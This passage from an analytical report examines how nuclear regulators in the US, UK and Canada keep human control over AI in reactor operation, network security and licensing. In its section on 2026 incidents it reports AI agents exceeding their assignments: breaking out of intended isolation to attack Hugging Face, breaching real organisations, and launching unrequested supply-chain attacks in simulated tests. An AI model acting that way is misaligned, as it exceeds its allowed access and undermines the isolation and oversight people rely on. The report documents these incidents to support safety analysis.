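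The Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, has a separate route, under which the Army authorises its own reactors and so decides how to staff them. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that in August 2026 the Army's Janus programme awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies to build and operate microreactors at military bases. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) describes plans for three of Radiant's one-megawatt Kaleidos reactors at Fort Benning in Georgia.

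These routes matter for civil plants because of a rule the NRC finalised in late 2026. It amends Parts 50 and 53 so that an applicant for a commercial licence can use analyses and test results from a reactor that either department authorised. The NRC describes this as an additional way to demonstrate a design's safety functions. The applicant must still meet every NRC requirement and identify differences between its reactor and the authorised one that could affect safety. Voluntary guidance on such applications took effect on 23 November.

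Opponents who commented on the rule included the Union of Concerned Scientists and New York's energy research agency. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports objections that the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight and that the Departments of Energy and Defense may accept different levels of risk. The NRC answered that its reviews would remain independent, and it added text clarifying that safety standards had not changed. Independent reviews depend on having enough experienced reviewers, and the agency has been losing senior staff.

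Assessing human control requires knowing how people operated the test reactor. Suppose a developer runs a prototype for 60 days with six engineers on site, then applies to run the commercial version remotely with one GLRO. If the engineers corrected small problems during the test, a clean record is weak evidence of how the reactor performs without them. The applicant should therefore disclose every intervention, including those that seemed too minor to report. It should also treat the smaller crew as a difference between the two plants, even if the hardware is identical.

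The first tests are also weak evidence that passive cooling works. Freedom Bunker describes this year's milestones as physics tests, with sustained power still to come. Fuel that has barely been used produces little decay heat, so these tests cannot show that the plant would cool itself after months at full power. Radiant's planned campaign of up to 60 days at full power would be much more informative, especially if the company deliberately cut off the cooling and nobody intervened.

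### Canada and the United Kingdom

For decades, Canada has allowed very small reactors to run unattended. The SLOWPOKE-2, a research reactor that several Canadian universities and laboratories have used, produces about 20 kilowatts of heat in a pool of water. Operators may leave it running for limited periods, typically overnight, with alarms that reach someone elsewhere.

The SLOWPOKE-2 needs no operator in the room, mostly because of its physics. The core contains so little spare reactivity that even if the control rod comes all the way out, the warming water soon stops the rise in power. As the fuel wears out, specialists restore some reactivity by placing beryllium plates above the core. This is the one change that could weaken that protection, and the automatic controller has no way to make it.

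The precedent is hard to apply to a commercial microreactor, which would produce hundreds of times as much heat and need enough reactivity to run for years. The CNSC has no separate class for such plants. A licensee would have to justify its minimum number of workers under the usual Canadian method, which starts from the events that demand the most from staff. If none of those events required anyone on site, the analysis might support an unattended plant, but the licensee would still need people for security, firefighting and repairs.

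The CNSC raised the issues of crew size and greater automation when it consulted on small reactors in 2016. In 2019, Global First Power applied for a licence to prepare a site for a microreactor at Chalk River in Ontario, the project most likely to test these issues. The company behind the design filed for bankruptcy in 2024, before the project reached the stage where the CNSC would have ruled on its operating crew.

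In Britain, Licence Condition 26 requires qualified people to control and supervise operations that may affect safety, but does not specify where they must be. Supervision by a remote operator with good data and a dependable shutdown switch might meet the condition. Running a reactor with nobody assigned to supervise it would almost certainly breach it, even if the reactor's physics made it very safe.

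The British licence is also tied to a site. If the control room were 200 miles away from the site, ONR would have to decide how to inspect it and whether the licence conditions covered what happened there. Having one operator run reactors for several licensees would also be difficult, because each licensee has to remain in control of its own site.

British regulators do not appear to have ruled on any reactor without operators on site. ONR's detailed review of the Rolls-Royce SMR concerns a 470-megawatt plant with a staffed control room. Last Energy, which is also in the American pilot programme, began the British site-licensing process for small reactors in south Wales in 2025, so its case may be among the first to show how few staff ONR will accept.

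### Harmful commands as well as missing ones

The case for fewer operators is strongest when the danger is that nobody acts, because a reactor that cools itself will keep doing so without an operator's help. But an AI controller adds the danger of a wrong action, and a reactor that can safely be left alone may still be unsafe if it receives a bad command.

The SL-1 accident shows that people can still cause an accident in a reactor that is safe when left alone. SL-1 was a small Army reactor in Idaho, a prototype for remote Arctic bases. In January 1961, while the reactor was shut down for maintenance, someone in its crew of three lifted the central control rod too far by hand. The chain reaction surged within a fraction of a second, and the resulting explosion killed all three men.

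Part 53 deals with this kind of danger mainly in the test on human error. The plant's safety features must withstand credible "errors of commission", meaning wrong actions, as well as omissions. A plant like SL-1 would be very unlikely to pass. However, the test refers only to human errors, so it does not cover a wrong command from an AI controller. The other four tests concern whether the plant needs human help, so they do not address harmful commands either.

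A licensee still has to consider the controller, because Part 53 also requires an analysis of event sequences, which it defines to include system failures. A controller that withdraws a control rod by mistake could therefore start an accident that the licensee has to analyse. Designers of conventional plants routinely consider such faults.

The gap is more likely to be in which failures the licensee considers. Engineers can usually list the ways a conventional controller fails: it sticks, stops or sends its maximum signal. An AI controller with access to several systems, like the controller of three valves described earlier, could also do harm by combining commands that are each within their normal range. An analysis would miss such a combination if it considered only one wrong signal at a time, or if it excluded the combination as too improbable even though nobody can calculate its probability.

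Part 53 allows a design to meet the test on human error with engineered protections, but some of these would not work against software. A locked cabinet, a second person's key or a confirmation screen can stop an operator's mistake, but would not stop a controller connected directly to the motors. A mechanical stop that prevents a control rod from moving too far works against both.

A rough calculation shows how much such a stop can matter. Engineers measure reactivity in units called pcm, and 1,000 pcm means that each generation of neutrons is about 1% larger than the last. Suppose that reactivity falls by 5 pcm for every degree the fuel warms. If a controller suddenly adds reactivity *ρ*, the fuel has to warm by about

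Δ*T* = *ρ* / 5

degrees before the chain reaction stops growing.

| Most reactivity the controller can add | Rise in fuel temperature | Final temperature, starting at 900°C |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 pcm | 300°C | 1,200°C |
| 4,000 pcm | 800°C | 1,700°C |

Developers of coated-particle fuel, which several microreactors use, commonly design for a limit of about 1,600°C. With a stop at 1,500 pcm, physics keeps this imaginary reactor below that limit whatever command the controller sends, but without the stop, the controller could add enough reactivity to push the temperature past it. If the controller added the reactivity quickly, the temperature could overshoot the value given by the formula. The claim that a reactor is passively safe is therefore incomplete until the developer has stated what the controls can do.

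A better test for an AI-controlled plant would be to assume that the controller sends the worst commands its connections allow, in the worst order, and check whether the reactor still meets the safety criteria. As in the 2023 British pilot, the licensee would not need a failure rate for the AI system. If the plant passed, the regulator could be less concerned about how capable or reliable the controller was. If it failed, the licensee could restrict the controller's connections, add a separate protection system or keep people in a role where they had time to intervene.

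Part 57 might come closer to this. According to genathekernel, developers would have to show that even the worst credible release stays below a dose limit, rather than analyse a long list of accidents. That analysis would include harmful AI commands, without mentioning AI, if "credible" covered anything the controller was physically able to do, but the gap would remain if the word covered only failures that designers considered likely.

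The NRC could also ask for this under Part 53. A licensee has to ensure that its design continues to pass the five tests, so a company that later adds an AI controller cannot rely on the original decision alone. But because the tests refer to human action and human error, the company could argue that the new controller does not affect them. Guidance that treated commands from automation the same way as human errors would prevent that argument.

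The operator's ability to shut down the reactor helps only if the operator notices the problem in time and the command reaches the reactor. Part 53 requires this ability, but its shutdown provision does not explicitly require the signal to bypass the automation. If a remote generally licensed reactor operator's command passed through the AI controller, a fault in the controller could both cause an accident and block the command. A separate link to a simple device that cuts power to the control-rod drives would avoid this.

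Licensees would be tempted to give a more capable AI controller a wider range, since it could use the extra freedom to save fuel or follow demand more closely. A microreactor's controls also need to move further as its fuel wears out, so a stop set for the first year may be too tight by the fifth. The licensee could let the AI system move the stop, which would defeat the stop's purpose, or send a technician to move it by hand once a year after engineers had checked the new limit. That yearly visit would probably give people more control over the reactor's safety than having a remote operator watch a screen.

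## Network isolation and cyber security rules

A mechanical stop limits the damage a controller can do, whatever command it sends. Cyber security rules limit who or what can send a command in the first place. They were written with hackers in mind, but they also restrict AI, because a model with no electronic route to a valve cannot open it, however capable the model is.

### The American rules

Section 73.54 (eCFR, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*) requires nuclear power plants to provide "high assurance" that their digital systems are adequately protected against cyber attacks up to the design basis threat, the NRC's description of the attackers a plant must withstand. The rule covers systems for safety, security and emergency preparedness, and support systems that could harm those functions if an attacker got into them.

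The licensee first identifies the equipment it must protect, which NRC guidance calls critical digital assets. It then writes a cyber security plan for the NRC to approve. The detailed procedures stay at the plant, where inspectors can read them.

The control-room adviser described earlier would probably be a critical digital asset if crews used it in emergencies, even though it controls nothing. The turbine-maintenance tool might be one too. In 2010 the Commission decided that the rule covers equipment outside the reactor systems if it has a connection to radiological safety. The Nuclear Energy Institute petitioned in 2014 to narrow the rule's scope, and the NRC (2021) refused. Once an AI system is listed as a critical digital asset, the licensee must evaluate every modification before making it. An update that screened out under section 50.59 would still need a cyber security evaluation.

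Section 73.54 does not prescribe a network design. The usual design comes from Regulatory Guide 5.71, first issued as NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010) and updated in 2023, according to Utility Dive. The guide arranges networks in five levels, from the internet at level 0 to the most important safety and security systems at level 4. Data may flow from level 4 to level 3 and from level 3 to level 2, but not back. Plants typically enforce this with a data diode, a device with a transmitter on one side, a receiver on the other, and nothing to carry a signal back.

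The guide is voluntary, but a licensee that commits to one-way links in its approved plan has to keep them. It needs NRC approval for any change that makes the plan less effective, and replacing a one-way link with a two-way connection would probably count as such a change.

Part 53 plants may choose a different rule, section 73.110, set out in eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*. It requires "reasonable assurance" and concentrates on attacks that could have either of two consequences:

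- a radioactive release that exceeds Part 53's dose limits
- the loss of digital functions that the plant's physical security needs.

The NRC's *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), the guide to this rule, describes an analysis of the whole plant, then its functions, then individual systems. The licensee can stop as soon as it shows that no attack could cause either consequence. A small reactor that cools itself might therefore need few cyber protections, but the licensee would have to check that this conclusion still held after later changes, such as a new AI controller.

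This analysis partly fills the gap in Part 53's tests for self-reliant plants, which cover human errors but not harmful commands from software. Section 73.110 requires the licensee to consider what an attacker could do after taking over the AI controller. But the guide defines a cyber attack as the work of an adversary, so the analysis does not seem to cover harmful commands that the controller sends by mistake.

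Under the guide, an attack on a support system also does not count as an adverse impact if it makes a safety system operate as designed and no sabotage of the reactor results. An attack that tripped 20 microreactors at once and cut power to 20 towns might therefore cause nothing that the rule is meant to prevent.

In June 2026 the NRC proposed to let new applicants under the older licensing rules choose section 73.110 as well. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would also cut about 19% of the security controls in Regulatory Guide 5.71, on the grounds that they concern general good practice more than plant safety. The agency extended the comment period in July and does not appear to have issued a final rule.

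The proposal would abolish separate notifications of cyber attacks because no licensee has ever made one. Licensees have used the general safety and security reporting systems instead, so the lack of notifications does not show that there were no incidents. The NRC is also changing its cyber inspections from every two years to every three. This is part of an overhaul, described in the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), that would cut baseline security inspections as a whole from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170.

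### The British and Canadian rules

In Britain, the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003 require each licensed site to have a security plan approved by ONR, and to follow it. Inspectors judge the plan using ONR's Security Assessment Principles. These are guidance that describes outcomes, including for cyber security and the supply chain, and largely leaves the methods to the licensee. A licensee could propose a one-way link or another design that protected the plant equally well. If the approved plan specified a one-way link, ONR would have to approve an amendment before an outside AI system could send anything back to the plant.

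Failing to follow the plan is an offence. Sellafield Ltd pleaded guilty in 2024 to cyber security failings between 2019 and 2023, including missed annual checks of its computer systems, and the court fined it £332,500. ONR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses.

Canada's detailed requirements are in CSA N290.7, an industry standard on cyber security for nuclear facilities. It covers systems important to safety, security, emergency preparedness and safeguards (the measures that show nobody has diverted nuclear material). Licensees must follow the standard when it is part of their plant's licensing basis. The Nuclear Security Regulations are binding in their own right, but the version made in 2000 deals mostly with guards, barriers and access to the site. In 2022 the CNSC proposed a replacement with explicit cyber security duties. Under either version, most of the technical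 detail comes from N290.7.

| | Binding | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Section 73.54, or 73.110 for Part 53 plants that choose it; the approved cyber security plan | Regulatory Guides 5.71 and 5.96 |
| United Kingdom | Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003; the approved security plan | Security Assessment Principles |
| Canada | Nuclear Security Regulations; the licence; CSA N290.7 if it is in the licensing basis | CSA N290.7 elsewhere |

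### How data leaves and advice returns

Suppose a plant hires an outside company to monitor its cooling pumps with an AI model. The arrangement might work like this:

1. Sensors on each pump measure temperature and vibration.
2. A plant computer sends the readings out through a one-way link.
3. The company's model compares them with readings from similar pumps and predicts that a bearing will fail in about three weeks.
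4. The company telephones a plant engineer.
5. The engineer checks the pump with a handheld instrument and decides whether to repair it.

Most network traffic relies on the receiver confirming that each message has arrived, but the one-way link cannot carry the confirmation. The sender therefore has to number its messages, and perhaps repeat them, so that the company can notice gaps. If the model filled a gap with an estimate without flagging it, its advice would look better supported than it was.

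Someone who took over the company's model still could not stop a pump, but they could make the model give wrong advice. The engineer's check would probably catch a healthy bearing that the model had classified as worn. But if the model classified a worn bearing as healthy, nobody would telephone the plant, so the engineer would not check it. A company that monitored 20 plants could miss the same fault at all of them.

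A one-way link also doesn't protect the data after it leaves. The readings might reveal when a backup pump was out of service, which would help an attacker. Section 73.54 covers data confidentiality as well as equipment. The British regulations protect sensitive nuclear information wherever it is, so an AI company that received it would have security duties too.

The person at the end of this path is a safeguard only if they can reject the advice. Suppose the company sent 30 recommended pump settings every morning and a technician typed them in without checking. The network link would still be one-way, but the company's settings would reach the pumps through the technician.

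### When commands can return electronically

Remote operation, which Part 53 permits for some plants, requires an electronic route into the reactor site. A link that only carries data out lets an operator in another state watch the reactor but not shut it down. The NRC's cyber security staff acknowledge in *Cybersecurity Enhancements* that remote access and autonomous operation could put the current approach at risk, because it relies on defending a perimeter.

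The guide to section 73.110 allows remote monitoring and control if the licensee's network design sets out the conditions. Under the guide, the licensee should also make sure that the connection gives attackers no wired or wireless route for any stage of the accidents and intrusions the licensee has analysed. This standard is demanding because the connection is meant to let someone outside affect the reactor.

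How difficult it is to meet depends largely on what the connection can carry:

| What returns to the plant | What an attacker who controlled the sending end could do |
|---|---|
| Advice to a person | Mislead that person |
| A signal that can only shut the reactor down | Shut it down unnecessarily, or withhold the signal |
| Power settings | Request any setting that the plant's own limits allow |
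| Software updates | Potentially change those limits, if they are in the software |

The separate shutdown link described earlier could also be one-way, carrying signals only into the plant. The device at the plant would need to recognise only the shutdown command. Engineers could test that device thoroughly, and an AI system at the remote centre could send the command without gaining any other control over the plant.

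Adjusting power settings and repairing software remotely both require a much more capable connection. For these uses, NRC staff have studied "zero trust", an approach in which the system checks which user or device sent each request and whether it has permission, even if the request comes from inside the network perimeter.

Zero trust would help stop an attacker who got into one computer from reaching others, but it gives less protection against a harmful request from an authorised account. If a remote operator let an AI assistant use their account, the network could confirm that the account had permission to change reactor power, but not that the operator wanted the change. A data diode blocks all incoming commands, including those from authorised users.

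### What AI systems have done on other networks

The evidence from 2026 comes from companies' computer networks and from simulations. None of it was a test against a nuclear plant.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

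Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on simulated networks, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or a supplier that the target trusts. Nobody had asked the model to do this, and the targets were outside its assignment. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3% of runs.

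These results show that AI agents can carry out long attacks without a person directing each step, and that a developer can wrongly believe it has isolated its agents. They do not give the probability of a successful attack on a reactor. A plant has equipment that is unfamiliar to most attackers, and many older protection systems are not digital. The institute's test also removed safeguards that ordinary users would face.

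They also raise doubts about the threat that plants prepare for. In its June proposal, the NRC says the design basis threat focuses on attackers who do not work for a state. AI could give such attackers abilities that previously required a large, expert team. The details of the threat are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes hundreds of AI agents working together. AI abilities may also change a lot in the three years between inspections. By its own ratings, OpenAI first treated a model as "High" risk for cyber attacks in February 2026 and placed Astra in its top category, "Critical", in September.

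### What isolation still protects

The Hugging Face incident is limited evidence against data diodes, because the agents' isolation depended on software and on people configuring it correctly. A data diode has no return path to misconfigure, so greater skill does not help an attacker send a command back through it. Physical one-way links are probably still one of the best ways to protect the systems that shut down and cool a reactor from capable AI.

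Network isolation works only if no connection bypasses it. In January 2003 a computer worm got into the network at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio through a contractor's connection that bypassed the firewall. It disabled the safety-parameter display for nearly five hours. The consequences were small because the reactor was already shut down and the crew had other instruments. The worm was not aimed at the plant and nobody was directing it, whereas an AI agent could deliberately search for such forgotten connections.

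The guide to Section 73.110 lists wired and wireless networks, the supply chain, portable media and physical access as routes for an attack. A data diode does not block attacks through the last three. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran even though their control systems had no direct connection to the internet.

AI tools are likely to increase traffic along these routes. If a plant had ten isolated AI tools and updated each one monthly, staff would carry 120 updates a year across the boundary. A digital signature can show that a file came from the supplier, but not that the supplier's own systems were secure at the time. Reviewers can also check conventional code for hidden instructions, although they may miss them, but they cannot read a learned model's weights in the same way.

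Some threats come from people already inside the perimeter. All three countries screen people who have access to sensitive areas, and the American threat description includes insiders. Screening is based on the assumption that an employee needs both the intention and the skill to do harm. An AI model could supply some of the skill an employee lacks, so security staff might have to worry about employees who have access to a system but do not understand it well.

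Information can also leak without passing through the protected network. The NRC's proposal would let staff discuss security-sensitive information on commercial encrypted calls and view it on networked computers under certain controls. The draft guidance is expected to cover precautions such as switching off recording and transcription. Otherwise, an AI assistant taking notes in a security meeting could send details of the plant's weaknesses to an outside company.

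Isolation also makes defence harder. Security fixes arrive more slowly, and an outside monitoring centre can detect an attack but cannot send a command to stop it. NRC staff have studied using AI to help analyse cyber events. Such an AI would be more useful if it could respond immediately. But the guide to section 73.110 warns that a monitoring centre's connections could give attackers a way in. A defensive AI with permission to disconnect equipment would be a valuable target for the same reason.

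A plant could let such a defender disconnect office computers but give it no access to the protection system. The guide also recognises protections that do not rely on digital systems, such as a pressure relief valve that opens mechanically. These would still work if an attacker, or the plant's own AI system, got past every network barrier.

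## AI in licence applications and in the regulators' own reviews

Most of the AI now in use at nuclear plants works on documents. Network barriers can keep commands from reaching a reactor, but they do not protect the documents that support its licence. Human control therefore also depends on whether the people who submit a safety argument understand it, and whether the regulator has enough staff to challenge it.

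### What plants use AI for now

Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes IEEE Spectrum as reporting that nearly all of the 94 American reactors had the chance to adopt AI this year and that most did. The magazine adds that the two main products, NIVA and Nuclearn, report to humans and have no role in operating the plants.

NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, became available across the North American fleet in August. Atomic Canyon (2026) built it with three industry bodies and tested it for six months. Staff ask questions in plain language and get answers with citations to the source records. They can also search for similar problems at other plants. A troubleshooting function was still in development, with a pilot planned for later in the year. This function would bring NIVA closer to the control-room adviser discussed earlier, because engineers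 would use it to diagnose problems, such as a pump that keeps stopping.

Some plants started earlier. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI* names Diablo Canyon in California as the first American nuclear plant to use generative AI. Its owner hoped to cut document searches from hours to seconds, according to Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*. Nuclear News reported in December 2025 that Southern Nuclear employees had built their own AI assistants, including one that helps review plant performance.

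Another common use is sorting condition reports, which staff write whenever they find something wrong. The reports cover everything from broken office chairs to leaking pipes, and experienced staff spend tens of hours reviewing them, according to Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*. Idaho National Laboratory developed a tool called MIRACLE to help. If a tool like this grouped a leaking pipe with broken chairs, the repair could come too late, even though the tool is not connected to plant systems.

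Nuclearn also wants its software to decide whether an equipment failure counts under the maintenance rule and whether the plant has to report an event to the NRC, according to *Automating 50.59s with AI*, a presentation by Fox, the company's chief executive. A mistake about reporting could mean that the NRC never hears about the event.

It is hard to tell how much plants rely on these tools. IEEE Spectrum reports that Nuclearn has more than 65 American partners, while the company claims more than 65 reactors worldwide in its slides. Both figures come from the vendor, and neither shows how often staff act on an answer without opening the source.

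### A licensing document drafted in a day

In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that an AI tool called Gordian had written a 208-page licensing document in one day. A team of people would normally need four to six weeks. The department worked with Idaho and Argonne National Laboratories, Microsoft and Everstar, the start-up that makes Gordian. FedScoop also lists the NRC as a collaborator.

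The task was to turn a safety analysis written for the department's own authorisation route into the form the NRC expects. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) explains how it worked:

1. The team gave the tool three safety documents that experts had written, including a preliminary analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor.
2. Experts wrote instructions for each step, which told the tool what each section needed and required it to cite its sources.
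3. The tool retrieved relevant passages, and a language model used them to write the text.
4. The tool checked its own work and listed missing or inconsistent information.
5. A human expert reviewed the result.

The document covered only chapter 5 of an application. The reviewer found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document" (a first draft). The department also praised the tool for finding gaps in the source documents. This may be its most useful feature, since people easily overlook missing information.

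But the tool sometimes had trouble telling a safety limit from an operating range. Suppose a reactor's coolant normally stays between 600°C and 700°C and must never exceed 800°C. A draft that gave 800°C as the top of the normal range would remove the entire 100°C margin but still read naturally, so a reviewer would notice the error only by knowing the right number or looking it up.

The comparison of one day with several weeks also leaves out the time experts need to check the draft. If an expert spent 20 minutes on each of the 208 pages, the review would take about 69 hours, or nearly two working weeks. That would still save time, but most of the work would be review. The department intends this division of work, with AI writing drafts and experts refining them. Its next steps include a second AI tool that checks drafts against NRC guidance and a scoring system that gives Gordian's work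 a confidence grade.

The test used public documents and an imaginary applicant, so it does not show that the NRC would accept the result. Real applicants are already using AI, though. Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) reports that Bill Gates, the founder of the reactor developer TerraPower, said in October 2026 that the company uses AI to check designs and to help with paperwork such as NRC permits. Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, told the newspaper that AI gets him "between 70 and 90% of the way there" and that the expert remains responsible for the result.

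Deadlines explain some of the interest in using AI for licensing. *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing* (Nuclear News, 2025) links the national laboratories' AI projects to the new 18-month limit on US licensing decisions.

### Who answers for an inaccurate document

In the United States, section 50.9 of the NRC's regulations requires the information that applicants and licensees give the agency to be complete and accurate in all material respects. The rule applies regardless of who or what wrote the text. If the 800°C error reached the NRC and mattered to the review, the applicant would be in breach even if every employee had believed the number.

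A case from the 1970s supports this strict reading. The owner of the North Anna plant in Virginia failed to tell the regulator promptly about a geological fault under the site. The NRC decided that a company could make a material false statement without knowing it was false, and that an omission could count as one. A federal appeals court agreed in 1978. An applicant could therefore hardly defend itself by saying that the mistake came from a language model.

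The Atomic Energy Act also requires applications for reactor licences to be made under oath or affirmation, so a person has to swear to the contents, which AI software cannot do. But the officer who signs an application of several thousand pages has not checked every number in it, and relies on engineers who did. If those engineers relied on an AI tool, the same oath would give less assurance that the application is accurate.

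Quality assurance rules are meant to make that chain of checks reliable. Appendix B to Part 50 requires someone other than the original designer to verify a safety-related design. The applicant may delegate quality assurance work to contractors but remains responsible for it. AI makes it less clear who the original designer is. Suppose an engineer asks an AI tool for a pump calculation, reads it and signs as the checker. The engineer chose the question and the inputs, and may have chosen among several outputs, so it would be more sensible to treat the engineer as the designer and have a colleague check the calculation.

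Section 50.9 also requires a licensee to notify the NRC within two working days of identifying information that has significant implications for safety. If an AI tool searches 30 years of condition reports and flags a pattern of cracked valves, but nobody reads the results for a month, it is unclear whether the licensee "identified" the problem when the tool flagged it. A licensee that runs such searches would be wise to assign someone to read the results promptly.

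In the United Kingdom, Licence Condition 14 requires the licensee to have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases, and Condition 17 requires quality management for anything that may affect safety. Under ONR's principles, the safety case should belong to the people in the licensee's organisation who are directly responsible for safety. Many licensees hire consultants to write the safety case, but the licensee must understand it well enough to use it. Knowingly or recklessly making a false statement to obtain a permission can be an offence under health and safety law. A licensee that submitted an AI draft without checking it might find it hard to argue that it had not been reckless.

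Canada's Nuclear Safety and Control Act makes it an offence to knowingly make a false or misleading statement to the Commission. This is narrower than the American rule, because it would not cover an AI tool's error that was submitted unknowingly. Licensees must still report inaccurate or incomplete records when they discover them. They must also follow CSA N286, the Canadian standard on management systems, where it is in their licensing basis.

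These duties make clear who is to blame for an error but do less to ensure that anyone finds it, because a company can accept responsibility for a document that none of its staff fully understands.

### Language models and plant changes

At an NRC workshop in September 2025, Fox presented slides on section 50.59, the American test for plant changes, and asked whether AI could do the whole assessment.

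His example used Claude Opus 4.1, then one of the newest models from the AI company Anthropic. The prompt was to screen a 2016 case in which a plant had not done a scheduled test of its turbine valves. The model answered with four screening questions. According to Fox, the industry's method has only two, and the model had confused screening with the earlier step of deciding whether section 50.59 applies.

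This is weaker evidence than it looks. The model's four questions closely resemble those on screening forms that some American plants have used for years, so the mistake may be partly one of format. Fox also gave a single example, with no error rate, and his company sells the alternative. Its system breaks the work into small tasks for separate AI agents, one of which challenges the others' conclusions. The slides rate each stage as follows:

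| Stage | Relative frequency | Difficulty for people | Difficulty for AI | Fox's verdict on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether the rule applies | 100 | Easy | Moderate | Ready to use |
| Screening | 10 | Moderate | Easier | Ready to use |
| Full evaluation | 1 | Difficult | Difficult | Possible, and useful for research |

Nuclearn's system makes more than 80 separate requests to a language model to complete the stage that people find easiest. If each answer had a 99% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, the chance that all 80 were right would be 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. At 99.9% it would be about 92%. Not every error would change the outcome, and the challenging agent might catch some, but a system can do well on each small question and still be unreliable overall because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of questions.

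Fox is most cautious about using AI for full evaluations, which are summarised for the NRC. He considers AI ready for the two earlier stages, but a wrong answer there can end the review without the NRC receiving anything. A plant that automated those stages would need its own engineers to recheck a sample of the changes that the AI had let through.

Anthropic and its competitors have released much stronger models since then, and a newer one might well avoid the mistakes in this example. No independent test of newer models on section 50.59 seems to be public. A useful test would give a model several hundred past changes without the decisions and count how often it let through a change that had needed approval.

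### Whether writing the safety argument is safety work

The most detailed objection to AI drafting comes from the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the AI industry. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that applicants produce licensing documents to work out what could go wrong, compare designs and explain why the chosen one is safe, and that the documents themselves are not the main purpose of licensing. Guerra has worked for many years at Adelard, the consultancy that advised ONR on AI, and Khlaaf is the institute's chief AI scientist.

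Suppose an engineer is explaining in writing why a backup pump will start during a flood, and halfway through she realises that the pump's power supply is in the basement. An AI tool might have written the page easily, but then she would not have discovered the problem.

British experience outside the nuclear industry gives this argument some support. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that contractors had produced a safety case for the aircraft that missed the danger, largely because those involved assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork. No AI was involved, but the accident shows that people can produce a safety case without understanding the hazards, and AI makes this easier to do.

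Guerra and Khlaaf also criticise a Microsoft proposal in which a user asks an OpenAI model to describe a diagram from a plant's application and then make a similar table for another project. They point out that anyone who needed such help would be unqualified for licensing work. This is a fair criticism of the demonstration, although an expert might have better reasons to use the same tool.

Their evidence about accuracy is less convincing now. They cite a 2024 test in which leading models correctly answered fewer than half of a set of short factual questions, and compare this with the 95–99% reliability that they say nuclear systems need. But the models had to answer from memory, while Gordian worked from source documents. A quiz score also measures something different from the failure rate of a safety system.

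Guerra and Khlaaf's concern about reviewers is harder to dismiss. They argue that automation bias makes subtle errors in fluent text difficult to catch, and that a careful enough review could take longer than writing the document. They cite a trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, but those tools date from early 2025. They also cite a NASA review that found no good evidence that language models can write safety arguments. The review also warned that automation changes what people do in ways that might make them more likely to fail.

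Better models would not necessarily solve this. Suppose an early tool makes ten serious errors in a chapter and an alert reviewer catches 80% of them, so two remain. A later tool makes only two, but the reviewer has learned to trust it and catches 30%, so on average 1.4 remain. The later tool makes 80% fewer serious errors, but the chapter that reaches the regulator contains only 30% fewer.

AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the US government to prohibit generative AI in permitting altogether. Guerra and Khlaaf also worry that models with access to sensitive nuclear data could leak it or help someone build a weapon.

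Neither the NRC nor the Energy Department seems to have answered the critique directly. The department's general position is that experts design, AI speeds up the work and experts validate the result. Microsoft's Nelli Babayan similarly told Reuters that the company's drafts are "created for human refinement", according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Teams Up With U.S. Lab to Use AI*. Idaho National Laboratory, Microsoft's partner, called the project early research. These statements address the risk of errors but not the critique's main argument, that people may learn less about a plant by correcting a text than by writing it.

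There is also some doubt about how long the department wants people to stay involved. In the AI Now Institute's *Atoms for Algorithms*, Khlaaf describes slides from the department as showing more ambitious plans, including "the elimination of human intervention". Her reading of the slides conflicts with the department's public statements.

A complete ban would probably go too far. Much of an application consists of reformatted tables, cross-references and descriptions that engineers have written many times before, and an AI tool that finds an inconsistency between two chapters can improve safety. The tool's role can also be narrow. According to Cowboy State Daily, a language model in a Wyoming research project will link established simulations of heat in nuclear fuel, move data between them and catch common errors, without inventing physics or making decisions. There is a stronger case for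 having people write the central argument about which accidents matter, why the protection is sufficient and what remains uncertain.

### AI inside the regulators

A regulator's staff can read a licence application with the same AI tools the applicant used to write it. The NRC's September 2026 workshop showed that the agency is interested in AI that helps its reviewers find information. The rules on regulators' use of AI come mostly from general government policy.

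**United States.** A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and keep it under human oversight. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. An AI system that decided whether a cooling design was adequate would clearly qualify. One that summarised a licence application for a reviewer might not, although the reviewer could easily miss whatever the summary left out.

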